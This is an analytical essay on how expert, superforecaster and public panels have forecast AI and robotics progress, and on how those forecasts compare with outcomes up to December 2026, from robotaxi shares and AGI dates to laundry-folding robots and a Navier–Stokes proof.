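It is difficult to keep people on a panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts. Murphy and colleagues report a 23% drop from the first wave, but if 339 experts completed at least one survey, at most 339 completed the first, so the drop was at most about 18%. Only another 4% had dropped out by the third wave. In the eighth wave, 264 of the original experts and superforecasters were still answering, at least two thirds of those who had begun. In 2019, by comparison, researchers could match only 49 of 352 people.

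A panel's average forecast can change when members leave, even if nobody revises their own forecast. Suppose 60 members of a 100-person panel think home robots are ten years away and 40 think they are 25 years away. The average is 16 years. If 20 of the more doubtful members leave before the next survey, the average falls to 13.75 years, which could be mistaken for growing optimism. A matched comparison avoids this error by using only the 80 people who answered both times. Their average was 13.75 years in the first survey too.

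A repeat survey can't show what people who left the panel now think. If a third of the panel has left and the rest have moved their forecasts one year earlier on average, those who left would need to have moved theirs two years later for the whole panel's average to stay the same. That seems unlikely if they left because they were busy, but quite possible if they left because they thought the survey's organizers took the hype too seriously.

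Staying on a panel may also change how people forecast. LEAP's members spend time every month thinking about AI, and the institute publishes the group's forecasts, so members can compare their own with everyone else's. Someone who finds that most colleagues give higher numbers may raise their own without having learned anything about the technology. This may be sensible, since a group's median is often more accurate than most of its members. But after a year or two, the panel's opinions may no longer change in the same way as those of other experts.

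### A fifth of taxi rides by 2030

In one question from the first wave, in the summer of 2025, panellists forecast the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide in 2027 and in 2030. Only cars at Level 4 or above on the industry's standard scale count, meaning they drive themselves with no human ready to take over, at least within a set area. The institute told panellists that the share had been 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024.

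This is a forecast of adoption, so a fleet that cannot drive in snow could still provide 20% of the nation's trips by carrying enough passengers in warm cities.

| Group | Median for 2030 | Middle half of the group's answers | Typical panellist's own 25% and 75% points | Growth per year implied by the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 10% to 40% | 8% and 35% | 105% |
| Public | 12% | 5% to 29% | 5% and 20% | 88% |
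| Superforecasters | 8% | 3% to 25% | 4% and 20% | 76% |

The last column is based on six years of steady growth from late 2024. The experts' median is two and a half times the superforecasters', but the growth rates they imply are closer. The share would have to slightly more than double each year to reach the experts' median, and grow by about three quarters each year to reach the superforecasters'.

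Experts also disagreed a lot among themselves. A quarter expected 10% or less and another quarter 40% or more. Murphy and colleagues combined everyone's forecasts into one distribution and worked out where its spread came from. For the experts, 53% of the spread came from each person's own uncertainty and 47% from disagreement. For the public, 66% came from disagreement, largely because individuals typically gave narrower ranges.

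Experts with high forecasts pointed out that Waymo was more than doubling its service every year, and expected wider use to produce more data, which would make the cars safer. Those with low forecasts cited the industry's broken promises. One argued that engineers have to adapt the cars to each region, down to single intersections, so success in Phoenix or Miami doesn't carry over easily to New York or Boston.

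In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also worked on the LEAP report, explains his forecast of driverless taxis' share of ride-hailing trips. He first checked what counts as ride-hailing, whether the definition of Level 4 was likely to change before 2030, and whether Tesla, Uber and Lyft would publish their trip figures as openly as Waymo does, because the share can't be calculated without them. He then looked at how other technologies had spread. Most start slowly, grow fast and level off, and he judged that driverless taxis were near the start of the fast growth.

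He took one doubling a year as his starting point, based on Waymo's figures and an analysis by Goldman Sachs. His forecasts of 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030 are almost exactly what 0.27% becomes after three and six doublings.

Before settling on these numbers, he imagined that they had turned out badly wrong and asked himself why. If they were too low, the likely reason was that regulators had been lenient and Elon Musk had turned many existing Teslas into robotaxis at once. If they were too high, regulators had probably cracked down after something like an accident. He noted that a single year without growth would matter a lot. By his method, it would halve the 2030 figure to 8.6%, close to the median superforecaster's answer.

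Mayland's figure for 2030 is near the experts' 20%, but his figure for 2027 is less than a third of their 7.3%. He suspects that experts expect driverless taxis to spread about as fast as AI improves, whereas he expects "dealing with regulation after regulation" in each new city to slow them down. The experts' two medians also fit together oddly. The share would have to triple every year to rise from 0.27% to 7.3% by 2027, then grow by only 40% a year to reach 20% by 2030. Growth can slow as a market fills up, but not usually when 93% of the market is still open. Perhaps many experts chose a plausible number for each year without working out the growth between them. The two medians may also come from different experts, so it's possible that no single expert forecast both.

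### Nine months later

The Forecasting Research Institute planned to start repeating old questions in the panel's second year, but it repeated one from the first wave slightly early, in the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The question was about how much AI will have affected society by the end of 2040. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that this was the first time panellists had updated an answer from the first wave. The institute had also devoted a recent wave to robotics, but it would need to repeat those questions to find out how panellists revise their robot forecasts.

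The impact question uses a scale that the writer Nate Silver modelled on the Richter scale for earthquakes. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panellists divided 100% probability among levels 5 to 10. The institute calculated each person's average level, so someone who gave 50% to level 7 and 50% to level 8 would score 7.5.

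| People who answered both times | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

This is the best measurement so far of how informed people revise their views on AI, because the people, the question and the target year all stayed the same. When the institute counted everyone who answered in each wave, experts' average probability for level 9 or above rose modestly, from 32% to 35%. The level that individual experts thought most likely changed more. In the matched group, the share who picked the technology of the century rose from 38% to 53%.

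Superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the two groups halved. People with a record of accuracy usually revise in small steps, but these can add up over nine months. The superforecasters may have been catching up with evidence that the experts had already taken into account, or adjusting toward published forecasts higher than their own; the averages fit both explanations.

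Most participants (74%) stayed within one point of their first answer. The rest moved further, 15% up and 11% down. Those are large changes, since the credit card and electricity are one point apart on the scale.

The participants who made large changes each moved by more than a point, so their changes alone add up to more than 0.26 points per participant, counting rises and falls alike. That is more than the experts' average rise of 0.20. Most of this movement cancelled out because nearly as many of these participants lowered their answers as raised them. If their typical change was 1.5 points in either direction, they raised the average by only 0.06 points, and most of the rise came from small upward changes by the other participants.

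The same thing could easily happen with a robot forecast. If 15 of 100 panellists moved their date for a home robot eight years earlier, 11 moved it ten years later and the rest didn't change theirs, the average would move about five weeks earlier. Surveying new people each year would make opinion look stable, even though about a quarter of the panel had changed their dates by at least eight years. Those 26 people would be the most interesting to question, since they might have seen the same robots and drawn opposite conclusions.

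Some of the large moves on the impact scale may be noise rather than changes of mind. Dividing 100% among six levels of historical importance is difficult, and a person who does it twice in one week might give different answers. Such noise produces rises and falls in roughly equal numbers, so it could explain much of the 15% and the 11% but not easily the upward shift in the average. The institute could measure it by asking a random part of the panel the same question again a few days later.

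We can learn little about robots from this. A panellist might expect AI to be as important as electricity because of its effects on medicine or office work, and still think a machine that can clean a bathroom is decades away. We can't convert a rise of 0.20 on this scale into a number of years for any robot milestone.

### A date for AGI that leaves out physical work

Panellists in the eighth wave also forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist, and the median expert's answer was 2050. The institute's definition of AGI excludes physical work, so this is not a forecast of when capable robots will arrive. To meet the definition, an AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

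The year 2050 is also not the earliest that useful robots could arrive. A machine that folds laundry or loads a dishwasher doesn't need to outperform lawyers and accountants, so it could arrive long before AGI in this sense, or long after.

The date also depends on AGI arriving this century. Panellists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert gave 80%. They then estimated when this would happen if it happens at all. Their medians were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Because of the 20% chance that AGI doesn't come this century, its overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). Interpolating between 2050 and 2065 gives about 2057 or 2058. This calculation is rough because the medians for the separate questions may come from different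 people, but the even-odds date is clearly some years later than 2050.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which does include physical work. LEAP's date for AGI is three years later, or ten after the adjustment, but it can't be a simple revision of the 2023 date, because AGI in LEAP's sense should be easier to reach than HLMI. LEAP's panel also includes economists and policy specialists, its members spend longer on their answers, and they forecast when a panel will agree that AGI exists, which may be well after it is built. Any of these differences could affect the date more than three years of news.

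### Robots in the slowest scenario

LEAP's first wave included a question that mentioned household robots, but the answers can't be used as a robot forecast. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for what AI can do at the end of 2030, rather than how widely people use it. Even in the slow scenario, household robots can make coffee and load and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes, though they are slower than most people and need a consistent environment and occasional human guidance. The same scenario also includes AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and make a three-minute song as good as a major label's.

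Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, objected that panellists could not choose anything slower. If the lowest option already includes robots that do chores, respondents may take it as the least they could reasonably expect and raise their own forecasts to match. Bouchard cited an earlier survey by the same institute in which the wording of a question changed the answers. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but one in 15 million when they answered with one chance in some number and were shown examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

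One of the LEAP report's authors replied that panellists had to choose the scenario that best matched the world, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario could still choose it. The author added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025. But the options could still have influenced panellists who understood the question, which is the effect Bouchard described. The extinction example is an extreme case, though, because people are especially bad at estimating tiny probabilities. The author said the institute was testing the effects of wording within LEAP. A version of the question with a fourth scenario, in which AI hardly improves, would show directly how much leaving it out affected the answers.

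Bouchard compared the slow scenario with three other forecasts to see whether it was actually fast for robots. Experts surveyed in 2020 and 2021 estimated that 47% of the time people spend washing dishes could be automated within ten years, a figure Bouchard admitted was confusing. The median Metaculus forecast for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032, and Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley expected a general-purpose humanoid for chores to take about another decade. The Metaculus and Jonas forecasts were for much more capable machines than the scenario describes. A slow robot that loads one familiar dishwasher with some help could exist years before a reliable one that works in any home, so the comparisons don't show that the scenario was out of line with other forecasts. The phrase "household robots by 2030" is too vague for such comparisons because it could describe either kind of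 robot.

There was also a problem with how the institute reported the answers. It wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario. But the institute had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. As titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forecast of how people will vote is not the probability of an event.

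Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose it anyway, because people disagree about what they have seen. The institute scores the forecast by squared error, so her best answer is the weighted average, 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15%, which is 28%. The original report would have presented this as a 28% chance of rapid progress, although she believes it is 20%. Another panellist might answer 28% because he expects the panel to split that way whatever happens.

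We can't correct the figures because we don't know which question people answered. The scenarios run to more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, admitted that he had misread the question, and others probably did too.

The institute accepted the criticism of its wording. By early December 2025 it had changed its report to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" progress best matches the rapid scenario, and it had made the same change to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, maintained that the mistake had no large effect on the main findings, each of which rests on several kinds of evidence. titotal agreed that one faulty question out of 18 doesn't discredit the rest. In the robotaxi question, for example, experts forecast a share of trips, which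 can be counted.

A few months later, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) also complained about a summary, objecting that the institute's post about the fifth wave had left out qualifications from the full report. Good Judgment certifies superforecasters, so it had a commercial interest in the disputed question of when AI would beat them.

The institute asked about the scenarios indirectly because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. A panel's votes can be counted, so the institute can pay for accuracy. titotal suggested first asking panellists for their own probability, then adding a question about the panel's vote that the institute can score. A question about household robots may not need a vote. The institute could ask for the probability that, by the end of 2030, a robot on general sale will load the dishwasher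 without help in at least nine of ten homes it has never entered, and then send an observer to check.

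## How the forecasts have turned out by December 2026

In 2017 Grace and colleagues wrote that many of the milestones in their first survey were forecast to occur within ten years, and that the outcomes would show how reliable individual experts were. The respondents answered in mid-2016, so those ten years have passed. Other forecasts can now be checked too, mostly about software, where a test score can settle a question quickly and cheaply.

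### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and specialists for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. Both groups had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did.

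| What happened | Probability specialists gave it | Probability superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

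The same advances in language models led to all four events in the table, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four. If the events were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one in 30,000 chance of all four happening.

The same forecasters who underestimated progress in software overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, and the two groups' median forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high. These are only two questions, but both concern hardware that, like robots, needs factories, parts and paying customers.

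Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and neither group's typical member did better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit these simple rules. Using the group's median forecast improved accuracy a lot but still did not clearly beat extending the trend. Anyone forecasting progress in robotics should therefore start from a trend line if one exists. Household robots usually lack one because nobody has repeated the same test in unfamiliar homes year after year.

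### Forecasts for 2025

A project called AI Digest ran a shorter contest for 2025, recruiting 421 people mainly through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than researchers in the big surveys did. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
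|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems, where 1 matches the human experts' baseline | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
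| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasts were good on benchmarks, though many of the forecasters had an advantage. While the contest was open, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of 413 ranked forecasters answered after the announcement. A rise to 40% within a year is much easier to predict from 24% than from 2%.

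The forecasts were furthest off on revenue, which they put too low. Their starting figure was out of date because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was nearer $6.4 billion. But even someone who knew this and expected revenue to triple would have forecast about $19 billion, which was still too low. Revenue measures adoption, so forecasters can underestimate how fast people adopt technology as well as how fast machines improve.

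People who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks just as well as those who expected it sooner. The accuracy of the benchmark forecasts therefore doesn't show that HLMI is on track for 2030, although the AI Futures Project observes that it would "naively" suggest this. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, people's short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to how dangerous they thought the century would be.

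It is also unclear whether the 2030 forecast includes physical tasks such as making beds. Epoch AI quotes a definition of HLMI that covers every task, "seemingly including robotics", while the AI Futures Project describes HLMI as covering every cognitive task.

### Overtaken within weeks

LEAP's panellists were less accurate in late 2025 when forecasting scores on a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on December 20, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

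The experts were almost certainly too cautious, though nobody can say by how many years. Their error looks like five years, but a reader commented below the post that the test had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The problems also change every quarter.

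METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a human expert. In January 2026, one of its staff published forecasts for the year's progress in software engineering. About a month later, the same person wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that the forecasts already felt "much too conservative". The Forecasting Research Institute reports that LEAP included a question on METR's measure in the spring. In early May, according to gentic.news, which relays a social media post, superforecasters expected the best model to succeed 80% of the time by December on tasks that take a person three to four hours. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, reportedly reached that level before the end of May.

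Anthropic had announced a preview of Mythos in April, so these forecasters may have been predicting the test result of a model that already existed. Misses of this kind also sound worse than they are. If a quantity doubles every four months, a forecast that is four times too low is off by only eight months.

### Twenty-seven years, or three

The most striking miss was in mathematics. AI researchers surveyed in the autumn of 2023 estimated that AI was 27 years from solving a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute named the seven prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. On September 8, 2026, less than three years after the survey, OpenAI published a solution to one of them.

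The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that constructs a vortex that spirals inward and stretches until the flow breaks down in this way. A smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which one of the official versions of the problem allows. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer program has checked every step.

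Does this meet the milestone as the respondents read it? The full wording is in an appendix to the survey by Grace and colleagues. The AI receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems and must "solve one without more input from humans". The problem certainly belongs on such a list, and the system solved it. The last condition is harder to judge, because OpenAI's staff did quite a lot while the agents were working:

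- They told some groups of agents to look for a proof that flows stay smooth and others to look for a breakdown.
- When about 100 agents solved a related problem, the Euler equations, the staff moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.
- They used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and passed them to the others.
- They switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model partway through.

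A strict judge could say that this breaks the rule. But the staff managed the work rather than doing the mathematics, and the ideas they passed around came from the agents. The strict reading also matters less under the survey's definition of feasibility, because a laboratory that has done this much could surely automate the passing of notes within a year. A top laboratory can also afford the work. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports OpenAI's estimate that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

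A more serious doubt is where the ideas came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the same family of problems with a colleague at Anthropic, and had put drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says neither its staff nor its agents saw this work, but that it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If the drafts did help, there was human input of a kind the survey's wording does not address.

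The milestone may not depend on this case. In May 2026 an AI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. A contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn AI alone had solved five of a set of 49 open research problems, and people working with AI had solved another five.

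The researchers' median of 27 years did not rule out an early date. If they had seen the same chance every year, they would have given it about 7% by the end of the third year. LEAP's experts did not do much better, despite having far more recent evidence. According to the writer Victoria Bazir, they gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. Spread evenly, that is about 5% by September 2026. As late as August 2025, *The Mathematician's Assistant* called the resolution of major conjectures by AI "a distant prospect".

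Respondents to the 2023 survey also expected a robot to wire a new house ten years before a machine solved a problem like this one, while Michie and Moravec would have expected the problem to be solved first.

### Robots, task by task

The best outside assessment of what robots can do is Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026). It examined 14 tasks in February, counting only robots that worked without human control, and sorted the tasks by how close they were to ordinary use.

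| Stage | Industry | Homes | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse | – | Inspecting things underwater |
| Pilot projects | – | – | Delivering food; carrying a person through a large building |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting parcels | Folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom | – |
| Serious limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects | Cleaning a kitchen; watering plants; taking out the rubbish | – |
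| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | – |

Robots had performed all three navigation tasks outside the laboratory, but none of the six household tasks. Rivière and Denain explain that small errors matter less in navigation. A robot can still cross a room if it is ten centimetres off course, but it will miss a glass if its reach is off by that much. Software trained in simulation also carries over to the real world more reliably when the robot doesn't have to grip anything.

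The IKEA row also casts doubt on a forecast by researchers surveyed in 2019, who expected a robot to beat a typical person at assembling an IKEA chair by about 2029. The closest demonstration Rivière and Denain found involved a simple shelf. The robot positioned planks of a single type, one of which had special handles, and a human did all the screwing.

Robots succeed more often at narrower tasks, so enthusiasts and sceptics can both cite accurate figures. Stanford's AI Index found that robots fail about 88% of household tasks (Ticong, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, 2026). The company Physical Intelligence averaged about 52% on the challenges that Benjie Holson set for humanoids, mostly with less than nine hours of training data for each. Its robots folded T-shirts and shorts correctly 95% of the time, and jeans and other harder items 75% of the time. A robot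 from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4%.

Most of these robots are three to ten times slower than people, but that matters less than it seems to. A robot working at a fifth of human speed for 20 hours a day still does four hours of human work, and its owner may be out rather than waiting for it to finish. Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is transfer, meaning whether a skill still works with new objects in a new place. In homes, they found good evidence of transfer only for laundry and tidying. One tidying robot, trained on data from about 104 homes, did nearly as well in unfamiliar homes as a version trained in those homes.

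Since February the evidence on transfer has improved somewhat, mainly through Physical Intelligence's April model, which folded T-shirts with unfamiliar robot arms. Progress in language models has helped robots less than we might expect. In Anthropic's tests, language models did far better when they supervised a specialised model that translated camera images into arm movements than when they moved the arm directly. The pair still did slightly worse than the specialised model alone, although the strongest language models helped with tasks that the specialised model couldn't do by itself.

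### Has laundry arrived?

The survey's laundry milestone, which had a median forecast of 2022 in the first round, requires a robot to match a clothing-store employee in quality and speed.

Robots are close to the quality the folding milestone requires, at least for simple items. DYNA's rental robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten businesses in three months, and 99% passed inspection. But the milestone covers the clothes a shop sells, which vary more than towels do.

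The robots fold well below human speed. DYNA's best rate for shirts is about 40 an hour, or 90 seconds each. If a practised shop employee needs 20 seconds, the robot takes between four and five times as long. Physical Intelligence's robots take at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans, and about twenty times as long for a T-shirt that is inside out. DYNA's napkin robot supposedly reaches 60% of human speed, but it folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one about every 100 seconds. That implies the person in the comparison took about a minute per napkin, so they were either working slowly or making a complicated fold.

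Rivière and Denain put laundry at the stage "validated in lab", but they allowed a robot to be ten times slower than a person, so this doesn't mean that robots have met the survey's milestone. By the survey's wording, the forecast date of 2022 was at least four years too early. The dates from the later surveys, 2027 and just before 2030, haven't arrived yet.

A household robot can be slow and still useful, so companies have more reason to make it reliable and able to handle new garments than to make it faster than a shop assistant. Matching a shop assistant's speed may therefore become feasible well before anyone demonstrates it.

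### The race

Survey respondents predicted when a two-legged robot would beat the fastest humans over 5 km of city streets. Their median date was 2028 in the first round and 2030 or later in the next two.

In April 2025 Beijing held a half-marathon for humanoid robots, and the winner took about two hours and 40 minutes, slower than many amateur runners. A year later, according to press reports, a self-steering humanoid from the phone maker Honor won in a little over 50 minutes, faster than the human world record of about 57 minutes. At that pace the robot would cover 5 km in about 12 minutes, compared with the human road record of 12 minutes and 49 seconds.

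The race was a different distance from the one in the milestone, and the robots ran in their own lane. But a robot that can hold that speed for 21 km can almost certainly hold it for five, so robots have probably met the milestone about two years before the original median date. The later surveys predicted a later date, so they were less accurate than the 2016 forecast.

Running on a closed road is more like Rivière and Denain's navigation tasks than like laundry, because the surface is predictable, engineers can practise in simulation, and the robot doesn't pick anything up.

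### Brooks marks his own work

Rodney Brooks has kept one of the longest public records of robot predictions with dates attached. In his January 2026 scorecard, he concluded that his 2018 predictions had "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". By mid-2026 he had scored every prediction dated before 2030, seven of them ahead of time, leaving 19 still to score.

Brooks chose the questions and scores his own predictions. Most of them also take the form "no earlier than" some year, so they fail only if the event comes early. Someone who had written "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would so far have at least as good a score. Only one of the 18 predictions in his table about cars includes a date by which something will happen. He predicted that some major city would ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and he now thinks that prediction is "in grave danger".

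So the scorecard mainly tests whether Brooks was too pessimistic. That was a real test in 2018, when carmakers were promising fleets within a year or two and many readers thought him gloomy. He did much better than the carmakers. His admission that he was too optimistic is stronger evidence than his passes, because his scoring rules didn't require it. He had said that a robot able to help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would come no earlier than 2028. In 2026 he still saw no solid demonstration of a robot doing even one of these tasks.

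Brooks's verdicts on his own predictions become debatable when a product resembles something he ruled out. He predicted that no driverless taxi in a major US city would take passengers between arbitrary places before 2032. Many people in San Francisco would say that Waymo does this now. Brooks has a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that seem to match a promise but rely on people in the background, and he points to the remote staff who advise Waymo's cars. His objection has some force. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights that the cars helped to block the streets. He also described a ride on which a Waymo would not take him to his own house (in Brooks's essay on time scales). But a forecaster who decides afterwards how much human help disqualifies a machine can avoid marking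 many predictions as wrong.

One of his newer predictions will be even harder to judge. He expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, but he doesn't say what level of dexterity would prove him wrong.

Gary Marcus, another sceptic, also grades his own forecasts, and counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus wrote that home robots would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026. "Very little product" is vague enough that he could apply it to a few hundred delivered robots that often need a remote operator, even if the company called the delivery a launch.

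### Too slow on software, too fast on robots?

Forecasters underestimated software in the tournament, the programming test and the Navier–Stokes proof, and they overestimated robots in the case of laundry and the carmakers' promises. There are exceptions to both patterns.

For software, the forecasts for 2025 were about right on most benchmarks and too high on SWE-Bench Verified. Alexander compared the 32 milestones from the 2016 survey with what had happened by 2023 and judged the experts' overall timing "just right". The large errors came after 2023. For robots, running came earlier than forecast. Holson, who builds robots for a living, told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers.

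The comparison also mixes different kinds of forecasters. The software forecasts were about test scores and came mostly from panels and contests whose members had no product to sell. The best-known failed robot forecasts came from chief executives announcing when customers could buy something. Carmakers' promises can't show that disinterested forecasters are too optimistic about robots. A better test is to look at researchers who made forecasts about both software and robots. Their date for laundry was too early, and their date for the race was probably too late. Their median date for LEGO assembly was 2024, which the state of furniture assembly suggests was also too early. Three tasks are too few to establish a rule, but it may matter that laundry and LEGO assembly both require hands.

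If an event is forecast for 2050 and happens sooner, we know right away that the forecast was too late, but we can't know that it was too early until 2050 has passed. In 2023, researchers' median forecasts put six of the 39 tasks more than ten years away. Even if all six medians were sensible, each task's chance of success stayed the same every year, and the tasks were independent, there would be a 53% chance of at least one success within three years, and journalists would write about that one. The Navier–Stokes result is therefore weaker evidence of a general bias than it seems. Company promises about robots have the reverse problem, because they often name dates two or three years away, which soon pass without the promised robots.

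The 2022 tournament avoids this problem because the organisers fixed the questions and deadlines in advance. Its results are the best evidence that forecasters underestimated how fast AI software would improve, at least up to 2025. No tournament of the same quality has covered household robots.

The robot forecasts that get a clear verdict tend to be about public events, such as a race or a product launch, rather than whether a machine can clean a stranger's bathroom. One reason is that testing robots is expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that it requires either large simulations or real machines, and someone has to reset the scene after every attempt. People also start to game a ranking once it matters. On RoboArena, where volunteers compare robot models in pairs, some teams signed up to run evaluations and then often failed to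 finish the ones they were assigned.
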